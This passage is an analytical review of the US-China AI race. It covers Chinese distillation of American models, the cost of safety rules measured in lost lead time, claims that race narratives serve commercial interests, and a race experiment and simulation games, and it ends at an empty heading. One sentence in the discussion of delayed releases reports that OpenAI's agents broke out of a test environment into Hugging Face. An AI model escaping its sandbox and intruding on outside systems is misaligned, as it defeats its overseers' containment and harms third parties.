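ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some grounds for expecting Chinese developers to slow down a lot if American ones do. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another, because they distill American models, copy proven methods, and buy training data after the price has fallen. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind with this help and would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. It relies partly on the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that would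 give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, but distillation lets the Chinese ones recover half of it.

These figures describe how far behind China would be without American help, not how much it would slow down during an American delay. At first, Chinese developers would have as much to copy as before. They would slow down mainly as they approached the American level and ran out of better models to learn from. An eight-month delay might therefore shrink the lead quickly at first and then more slowly. Whether the lead disappeared would depend on how well Chinese companies could advance on their own.

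Amodei's plan works against this effect. If the United States stops distillation, Chinese developers will depend less on American models and have less reason to slow down when American companies do, but the American lead will be longer. With a 13-month lead, American companies could wait eight months and still be five months ahead, even if China did not slow down. The lead would take time to reach 13 months, because Chinese companies would keep what they had already learned. A government that wants to rely on the longer lead therefore has to block distillation well before it slows its own companies.

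Companies could also continue developing at full speed but release each model later. They would keep their real lead and give Chinese companies less to copy, and ChinaTalk suggests this might even widen the gap. However, delaying release protects only against dangers that begin with release. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face from a test environment.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that computing power matters more than a lead of a few months. The United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. He estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research roughly 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. At that rate, American developers who were two months behind after the eight-month delay would catch up in a little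 over two months. This assumes that Chinese companies could not catch up again by copying, as they have done so far. It also assumes that a brief Chinese lead would do no lasting harm, which people who believe that the winner takes everything would not accept.

### What the precautions cost

Losing two months would be a heavy burden compared with most of the safety rules that American legislators have debated. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that such rules would add only 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. His estimate covers laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find.

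He bases his estimate of what the tests would cost on two nonprofits that do similar work, METR and Apollo Research, whose yearly budgets he puts at $5 million and $15 million. He assumes $25 million for a company, because companies pay higher salaries. He expects GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 percent overall. He adds another 1 percent for likely future demands, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are.

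Alexander puts the American advantage in computing power at ten to one. If each training run costs 2 percent more, the advantage falls to 10/1.02, or about 9.8. He also equates the tenfold advantage with one to two years of progress, which makes it possible to convert the cost into time. If every equal percentage increase in computing power buys the same amount of time, 2 percent is worth

log(1.02) / log(10) ≈ 0.0086

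of one to two years, or three to six days. If he has underestimated the cost by a factor of ten, the rules would cost one to two months.

His figure depends heavily on guesses by a few people in the industry about staff and delay. A share of the training budget is also the wrong measure for a law that makes companies wait. Amodei's waiting period could delay companies by up to 60 to 90 days, although they would lose less time if older models kept doing research in the meantime.

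Alexander doubts that safety rules would slow the United States relative to China at all. Cybersecurity rules also keep out spies, and chip tracking would make smuggling harder. A modest rule might also prevent an accident that would provoke much harsher rules. Parrack makes a similar point about pacing. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026, so a steadier pace might have been just as fast.

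### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

A government can decide how much of its lead to use for safety only if it knows how large the lead is. ChinaTalk adds two months to the usual estimate of seven months, because American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Epoch AI's range is four to 14 months, so a six-month delay could leave the United States anywhere from two months behind to eight months ahead. Officials determined not to fall behind have to plan for a four-month lead, which leaves much less time for safety than the average suggests.

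Theft could remove the lead. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal finished models or the methods behind them. Citing RAND, he says AI companies are not on course to protect themselves against a state. He proposes using the extra time to improve security. This makes sense, but if a company holds back a finished model for eight months, thieves could steal it during that time.

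Even a secure lead helps safety only if officials choose to use some of it for that purpose, and they may prefer to keep it all. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Amodei's own wording makes Sacks harder to rebut. NDTV reports that Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", and anyone who takes this literally can never agree to slow down, even by a month. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the United States should lead on, by how much and for how long. Without answers, nobody can tell when its lead is larger than it needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the country has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions,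 but this leaves open how much of the advantage it should keep in reserve.

Competition among American companies discourages them from using a lead over China to slow down. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called a six-week delay at Anthropic "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is at most a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over China, but it is half of a three-month lead over a domestic competitor. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to OpenAI or Google long before any Chinese company catches up. A lead over China does not relieve this pressure, so the plan works only if American companies slow down together, by agreement or because the law requires it.

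### Why supporters distrust Chinese developers

Supporters of this position say they are responding to the actions of the Chinese state and Chinese companies, and to what the state could do with powerful AI. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, linked leadership in AI to American military and intelligence strength and said that Chinese laboratories large and small were using methods such as distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. A company would presumably object to such conduct by developers from any country.

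Those who want to keep a lead over China worry about more than misconduct by Chinese developers. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei set aside whether DeepSeek threatened American companies like his own and defended chip limits as a way to keep democratic countries ahead. Astral Codex Ten says outright that people who take superintelligence seriously do not want dictators to have it. By this reasoning, a Chinese developer could behave perfectly well and still be dangerous, because the Chinese government could use what the developer built.

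Amodei's treatment of domestic competitors partly supports this explanation. He wants to cooperate with OpenAI and Google even though they compete with Anthropic for customers, so commercial competition alone cannot explain why he treats Chinese companies differently. Racing may still play a part. Blocking fraudulent accounts responds to conduct, but chip limits apply to all Chinese developers, including those accused of nothing. Wanting the largest possible lead also goes further than wanting to be safe from attack. Anthropic could also profit from the limits, since NDTV notes that cheaper Chinese models threaten its market share.

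It is unclear whether supporters of keeping a lead would accept parity with China if the copying stopped. Amodei probably would not, because he objects to any authoritarian state building powerful AI first. His suspicion would then be mainly a response to the Chinese state's power. That is ordinary security competition, though in practice this motive is hard to separate from a wish to win.

### How China might respond

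China can retaliate against attempts to hold it back. NDTV points out that Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths, which go into American missiles and drones, and that American data centers rely on many Chinese components. Measures to protect the lead could therefore slow American progress too.

Chip limits could also make China more willing to take risks. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the rival's enmity, so a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.2 give a safety level of 0.5. If chip limits widen the lead to 0.15 and change nothing else, safety rises to 0.75. But if they also convince Chinese leaders that defeat would be intolerable, and enmity doubles to 0.4, safety falls to about 0.38. A longer lead makes the leader safer only if the lead grows proportionally more than the rival's enmity.

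The New Indian Express makes a similar objection using the model by Roussel and colleagues. It argues that when the leader pauses and the trailing state races, the trailing state stops once it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and taking away its chips does not make it more afraid. It criticizes Amodei for writing three paragraphs about chips and only one sentence about sharing information on incidents with Beijing.

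Supporters reply that a lead can help cooperation. Anthropic expects a large lead to strengthen American efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. Such a lead could equally convince Beijing that safety talks are a way to keep China behind, and Chinese state media have already called Amodei's plan containment. Alexander suggests that if the United States showed that it took safety seriously, people in China who want more caution would have more room to act. This is easier to reconcile with the models, because it could make Chinese leaders more afraid of AI without making them more afraid of the United States.

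### The danger of a slow approach

Sarah Kreps warns that states could miscalculate during a long period of uncertainty, which casts doubt on slowing down at all. Taking an extra year or two for safety research would give governments more time to misjudge each other. For example, Chinese intelligence might wrongly conclude that an American laboratory was a month away from a decisive system, and Beijing might sabotage the laboratory. If the chance of such a mistake were 5 percent a year, it would be about 14 percent over three years.

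Holding back finished models could add to the problem, since China would know less about what American companies had built. Outside evaluators might reduce that uncertainty if Beijing could see and trust their findings. A hotline for reporting AI incidents might also help. The White House has agreed on one with China, and Amodei welcomes it.

But moving faster would leave developers less time to learn to control their systems, which is what worries Amodei. A government that feared both war and a loss of control would want to slow down and let its rival see what it was doing, which is hard to do while keeping its best models and methods secret.

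## The case that the race is commercial and the Chinese threat is exaggerated

In his book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge University, argues that the real race is between American companies. He disputes the claim that China is racing, and argues that Americans with something to gain have promoted it. People who fear a race with China and people who want to win one mostly accept that claim. If he is right, an American laboratory that shortens its tests is mainly reacting to other American laboratories.

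### What the chapter denies

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls one strong version of the race story a fiction, the version in which the United States and China are each trying to build superintelligence first so that they can dominate the world for good. This would require AI to speed up AI research and the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely. He thinks that could plausibly happen one day, as shown by the long passages from his chapter quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). But he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he saw little sign that China was trying. The people promoting the story were nearly all in the West, and many stood to gain from it through investments, looser rules or influence. Meanwhile, companies based mostly in the United States were racing each other to artificial general intelligence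 (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people.

This is compatible with a milder kind of state rivalry. China is openly seeking an advantage with its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, even if nobody in Beijing is pursuing superintelligence. But a government that wants the best factory robots can come second and still have good robots, so it has less reason to take risks than a government that expects to lose everything if it comes second.

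Others have reached the same conclusion. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) did not think the two countries were in such a race, although they saw the rhetoric moving toward one. Rendall and colleagues (2026) did not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. These judgments are not fully independent, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worked on both papers and the later one draws on Ó hÉigeartaigh.

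### Who promotes the race narrative

In their unpublished paper *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim examine the people behind the story of an AI race. One of the four also wrote Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is largely based on the paper. The article traces the story's history from 2017 onward through testimony, advertisements, lobbying papers, contracts, donations and careers, and examines who gained.

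One of its earliest cases concerns OpenAI. According to a New Yorker report that the article cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later decided that the claim was just a sales pitch. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data.

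Military suppliers also used the story of a Chinese threat. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and the software company Palantir, whose chief executive made similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America had to win "the AI War".

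*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how companies have also used the arms-race argument to oppose regulation. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them support from their own government and perhaps from others.

These cases show that people who told the story often profited, but not that they profited because of it. The Pentagon might have bought Palantir's software without hearing about China, and the article doesn't compare companies that used the argument with similar ones that didn't. The case against Altman is stronger because he made a specific claim about a secret program, and an official who heard it came to disbelieve it. Wang's figure also looks doubtful given the large American lead in private investment in 2025, although he was speaking earlier and may have meant government spending.

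Someone who profits from a warning has a reason to exaggerate, but the warning may still be true. The sensible response is to give their claims less weight and look for evidence that doesn't depend on them.

Companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China, while Nvidia, which sells them, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks said winning meant that the world runs on American technology. People thus cite the same race as a reason both to withhold chips and to sell them, which suggests that many choose a policy first and then use the race to justify it. A company that sells to China also has a reason to understate the threat, because it gains when officials think the danger is small.

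### How American policy came to focus on China

Commercial lobbying does not explain the chip controls of October 2022 very well, since several large American companies lost business as a result. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, traces the controls to two ideas, neither of which began as a commercial argument.

The first idea was compute governance, the proposal to control AI by controlling the chips that train and run it. It came from researchers who worried about dangerous AI in general. A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, whose co-writers included Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, treated computing power as a key factor. The second idea was to use chokepoints, technologies that a rival needs and cannot easily replace.

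According to Triolo, the worry that anyone, including terrorists, might misuse AI became a worry in 2021 and 2022 that one authoritarian state might misuse it or reach AGI first. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, linked advanced computing to national security in a speech in the fall of 2022, and the first broad export controls followed that October.

Triolo says that former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) drove much of this work inside the government. Transformer names Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House advisers. Chhabra later testified to the Senate for Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, so the article does not flatter the publication's own backer.

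Shared employers and grants show that these people knew each other, but don't show that they misjudged China. Someone who believes that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world has a reason to favor chip controls even without a financial stake in them. Triolo and Ó hÉigeartaigh agree that Washington has the wrong picture of China, but Triolo blames a sincerely held theory more than Ó hÉigeartaigh does. If he is right, exposing who profits will not correct the error among officials who have no financial stake.

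Amodei's views have changed. Triolo recalls that in 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Amodei now wants the largest possible lead. Triolo finds this hard to justify now that the risks are more pressing, but Amodei may have decided that a race was coming anyway and it was better to win it.

A weak point in Triolo's case is his claim that all the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection with the armed forces. CSET's 2021 study found that most suppliers of AI equipment to those forces were young private technology companies, so a company with no military customers today could gain some within a year.

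### How a false story can come true

In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the harms of a race from the harms of talking about one. A race can lead developers to cut corners on safety and can make conflict between states more likely. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because people who feel threatened are less willing to debate risks openly or to work with the other side.

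Transformer gives two examples of the second kind of harm. In summer 2025, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation at an event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives criticized him for mixing with Chinese AI officials. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that talk of a race can weaken the people in both countries who most want to avoid one.

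Talk can also start the race it describes. The simplified version of the model by Roussel and colleagues makes it possible to work out how much suspicion this takes. Take the case in which a disaster is four times as bad as victory is good, with the same payoffs as before. If a state thinks its rival is racing with probability *q*, pausing is worth

0.50(1 − q) − 0.60q

and racing is worth

0.25(1 − q) − 0.18q

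A government that would prefer a joint pause will still start racing once *q*, its estimate of the chance that the other government has started, rises above about 0.37. Its new data centers and growing secrecy then give the other government a good reason to raise its own estimate above that level. A false report that one government is racing can therefore lead both to race.

A false report can lead states to race only in a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would race anyway. People who blame the race narrative for the danger therefore assume that both governments would otherwise be fairly cautious.

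Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that some officials will push for superintelligence because they expect it to bring lasting dominance, while others will dismiss that as fantasy but still support some of the same measures to stay ahead in an important technology. He expects this disagreement to make agreements fragile, since deterrence depends on both sides having a similar idea of what the weapon can do.

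Restrictions can have the same effect as words. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes an escalation in which the United States takes harsher steps to hold back Chinese AI, and a cornered China looks for leverage, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American developers use. Triolo fears that if Beijing came to believe an American company was about to reach AGI with those chips, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not have. This is a security dilemma made worse by a race narrative, and it would be hard to tell afterwards which had contributed more.

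In June 2026, Cambridge University published essays by British experts who gave a similar warning. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they thought the arms-race framing was powerful less because it was accurate than because it could become self-fulfilling. This argument is hard to test, because if China starts racing, people will disagree about whether the warnings were right or caused it.

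### What China is trying to do

China's official documents have mostly focused on using AI, not on reaching superintelligence. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that the United States and China are not converging on the same path to leadership.

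Some results fit the view that the race is commercial. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported in May 2025 that China filed more than 70 percent of the world's AI patents and was supplying models for ports and power grids abroad, while the United States dominated the most-cited research. Patent counts are a poor guide to technical strength, but they indicate where companies expect to make money.

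The evidence since then is more mixed. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this cautious and notes that the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less momentous than the English. Still, the country's main economic plan now mentions AGI, which the AI+ Initiative did not.

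Company leaders have been bolder. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI the company's primary objective. In September 2025, Wu went further and called superintelligence the ultimate goal. The next month, NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite that report as evidence against their own view.

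Executives in Hangzhou can use grand goals to attract investors as easily as those in San Francisco, so anyone who discounts Altman's statements for this reason should discount Wu's too. If Wu means what he says, Chinese companies have joined what Ó hÉigeartaigh describes as a race between American companies, but the race may still be commercial.

Chinese scientists are also divided. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. A country that acted on this view would invest in robots, and an American observer might not recognize that as part of a race.

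### Could China be hiding its aims?

A government that secretly wanted to win a race to superintelligence might publish the same plans, so its actions are better evidence. Transformer argues that a serious state-led AGI program would need central control of computing power, and it finds no concerted effort by Beijing to establish that control. But the American government hasn't centralized computing power either, and few people conclude that the United States isn't competing. Checking for central control can show whether a country's AI development is state-led or commercial, but not how fast it is.

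Amadori and colleagues point to two signs of growing government interest. One is a plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics, for which they cite the Bank of China. The other is a Reuters report that Chinese authorities told AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or become bargaining chips. Neither settles whether China is racing to superintelligence. The investment would fit a plan to automate factories at least as well, and the government might discourage travel simply because it distrusts Washington.

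Triolo says the planning commission approves AI data centers and tracks the country's computing power, and worries that it could one day give one or two companies priority for advanced chips. That would be a clearer signal, and it would make the claim that Beijing treats AI like electricity much harder to defend.

### Is China unwilling to race or unable to?

Chinese developers spend much less than American ones. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison exaggerates the difference because Zhipu is only one of several Chinese developers, but the wider pattern is real. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Transformer's article that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical integration, while American companies put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centers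 to create AGI.

Chan attributes this partly to limits on the industry and partly to Beijing's priorities, and the two explanations have very different implications. In a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, a speaker quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem: "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, similarly says it would make no sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less capital to bet everything on scale. Chinese laboratories may therefore say they prefer other approaches because they lack the resources to compete on scale.

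China's spending may be modest because chip limits keep it from racing, in which case the low spending is no reason to lift them. But if Beijing would concentrate on applications anyway, the limits address a problem that hardly exists and give China a reason to feel threatened. The evidence so far doesn't show which explanation is right, because the limits have been in place since before ChatGPT came out.

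China's own chip production may eventually help answer the question. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire explains that the two countries now have separate chip industries and that the key measure is total computing power, since many weaker chips can, up to a point, do the work of fewer strong ones. UTS was impressed by Huawei's Ascend 910C chip, while ChinaTalk ran a headline saying Huawei could not catch Nvidia. If Huawei makes enough chips and Chinese developers still concentrate on cheap, widely used models, Ó hÉigeartaigh's interpretation will look much more plausible. If they start enormous training runs, it will seem that a lack of hardware had been holding them back.

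### Chinese safety rules and promises

Beijing has burdened its own companies with regulation for years, which a government determined to win above all else would avoid. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments and algorithm registration for services offered to the public that could influence opinion. UTS also describes tight state controls on AI in finance, transport and public services.

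These rules show that Beijing will accept some delay to keep control, but they deal mainly with what a chatbot tells the public. A model that avoids every forbidden political subject could still escape its developer's control or help someone design a weapon.

Company promises address those dangers more directly. Zhipu joined American and European developers in signing safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set, which is also voluntary. Triolo says that some advanced Chinese models were released without the safeguards that companies such as Anthropic use against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, although Anthropic apparently tested DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and did not find them dangerous.

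At the Paris summit in February 2025, China introduced its AI Safety and Development Institute, a network of organizations that study model testing and risks such as fraud. A few months later, Chinese academics and safety researchers joined a meeting in Singapore on research priorities, but no leading Chinese AI company attended. Triolo wants American companies to admit Chinese ones to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, partly so that each side can learn whether the other keeps its promises. Outsiders currently have little basis for judging whether Chinese developers are more or less reckless than American ones.

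### A threat without a race

Even if China has no interest in superintelligence, Chinese models can worry other governments. A company that builds a very good programming model for banks has also built one that can find flaws in the banks' software. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, is only months behind the best American models in cybersecurity. Because its weights are open, criminals and foreign armies can use it regardless of what Z.ai intended.

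Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't claim that China is harmless, and his argument does not remove this danger, but it does affect what a sensible response would be. An American government worried about GLM-5.3 could repair vulnerable software, watch for attacks and press Beijing about the release of dangerous models without asking American companies to move faster. To justify accepting less testing at home, it would need the stronger claim that second place is worthless.

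## What experiments and simulation games show about people in a race

The models of AI races assume that developers calculate which choice benefits them most. Experiments and simulation games can test how people behave when a competitor is close. The most direct experiment on an AI race suggests that people tend to copy a competitor's risk-taking, but it included no foreign rivals.

### A race between two players

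Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a race model into an online game. Two players each run a company and choose in every round between safe development, which moves the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. These speeds are the same as in the worked example from *To regulate or not*, an earlier paper Han worked on. After each round from the fifth on, the game has a 20 percent chance of ending. The player ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players share the prize.

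Players also earn points in each round. Two safe players get 1 point each and two unsafe players get 2. If they choose differently, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The drawback of unsafe development is that a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback is

q = p × (unsafe rounds / all rounds)

where *p* is the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. If the maximum is 60 percent, a winner who chose unsafe development in five of ten rounds has a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

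The average race should last nine rounds. Players who make the same choice in every round can expect to earn the following points.

| Situation | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, a player does better by developing unsafely, whatever the rival does. With the higher maximums, a player does best by making the same choice as the rival, so the game resembles the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

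But players can change their choice between rounds, which gives them a strong incentive to take a small risk. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always plays safe. A player who takes one unsafe step and eight safe ones wins by half a step, with a 10 percent risk of a setback. That player earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for one who takes only safe steps.

### What the players did

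Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered their main predictions. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected players' general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict how often they chose unsafe development. Instead, players chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

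The researchers later added the version with a maximum risk of 10 percent, in which players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time. This suggests that people respond to risk when the difference in risk is large enough, but the evidence is weak. The difference in players' choices is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the regressions, which account for players' backgrounds. The versions also ran at different times with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of players in the 10 percent version and 23 percent in the 60 percent version.

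After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Exploratory findings of this kind are less reliable than confirmed predictions, because anyone who examines enough patterns will find some by chance. The clearest one was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their rival had done so. In one regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.863, which converts to an odds ratio of

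e^0.863 ≈ 2.4

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a player chooses unsafe development half the time after the rival plays safe, the odds are 1. After the rival plays unsafe, the odds rise to 2.4, or a chance of about 70 percent.

The preregistered regression, which allows some pairs to be riskier overall than others, gives a smaller odds ratio. For a player whose own last move was safe, the ratio is 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. The direction of the effect is the same, but its size is uncertain.

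It is also unclear why players copied each other. An unsafe move gains ground, so a player may copy it to avoid losing the race, or may simply want to retaliate. Fernández Domingos and Han note that people often copy their partner's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, which involve no race. Their evolutionary model suggests that copying can also benefit players in the race game.

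### Did falling behind make players less safe?

The data give little support to the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development. In the most favorable regression, each extra step ahead reduces the odds of an unsafe choice by 26 percent. The p-value is 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out what the player did in the first round. In a simpler regression without interactions, players who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

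Even the favorable result applies only when both players have just made a safe move. Adding up the coefficients from that regression gives the effect in the other situations.

| Last moves | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice per extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 26% lower |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 7% lower |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 19% higher |
| Both unsafe | 23% higher |

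The paper reports a significance test for the total effect only in the top row, so the other three figures may be due to chance. But players chose unsafe development more than half the time. After they did so, those who were behind showed no sign of taking more risk than those who were ahead.

The claim in the title could still be right. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so players who are more willing to take risks tend to lead. This would hide any tendency for players to take more risks when they fall behind. To test for that tendency, the experimenters would have to randomly assign who starts behind.

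The rules also give players who are behind a reason to take risks that is unrelated to wanting to win. Only players who win or tie can suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up can take risks to earn the higher round payments without facing a setback. This is a poor match for AI, since a laboratory in second place can still release a dangerous system.

Earlier contest experiments offer some evidence that people who are behind take more risk. Fernández Domingos and Han report in their review that people often take more risk when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes more of the prize. Similarly, a hockey team that is a goal down in the last minute may replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, because it will probably lose anyway and conceding another goal would matter little.

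But the same review finds that the effect varies with the rules and with the person's gender, current rank, and wins or losses in earlier contests. Competition can also weaken the incentive to innovate. Few of these experiments resemble an AI race, in which a risky move speeds up progress but adds to a danger that arrives later. They are therefore a poor basis for assuming that a Chinese laboratory half a year behind will be more reckless than an American leader.

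The experiment is even weaker evidence about state rivalry. Every player had a competitor, so it is unclear how many of the unsafe choices were due to competition. Unsafe development also paid more in each round, so a player working alone might have chosen it too. Players represented companies and did not know who their competitor was, so the closest real-world parallel is commercial competition. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas the most serious AI accidents could harm everyone.

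### Games with officials and experts

Simulation games are less controlled than experiments, but they can include governments and players who know how governments work. Intelligence Rising typically has four teams, which play technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms". The firms stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a very powerful system.

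These results connect commercial competition with risk-taking, and state rivalry with conflict. This fits the view that companies would cut corners even without a foreign rival. But the developers designed the game to resemble a race, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so the players' racing is not surprising.

The person running a game can also influence how it turns out. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The players' decision is some evidence of how informed people behave under pressure. But the higher risk of invasion was the moderator's judgment, so the session can't confirm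 that export controls raise that risk.

RAND runs a larger series of games about crises involving AGI. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 two-hour sessions based on nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session. He says the players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in one of the series' *Infinite Potential* papers that a scenario about viruses designed with AI had 119 participants over ten sessions, including senior government officials.

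*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario closest to an AI race, Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. They discussed options prepared by their staff and made recommendations to the US president.

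Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favored speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed normal government procedures.

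The players all had the same information about China, so their disagreement came from what they already believed or from the discussion. This fits the models, in which a government takes more risk when it fears defeat more and disaster less. But people who say China is the greater danger will naturally recommend doing more about it, so the finding does not show that rivalry changed anyone's mind. Favoring faster development also does not necessarily mean accepting less testing. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and a company could benefit from both without shortening its safety tests.

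The scenario also assumes that Beijing is racing to AGI, which Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes. The exercise can help predict how American officials would react to such news, but not whether China would start a race or how it would respond to an American one.

### An experiment on national rivalry

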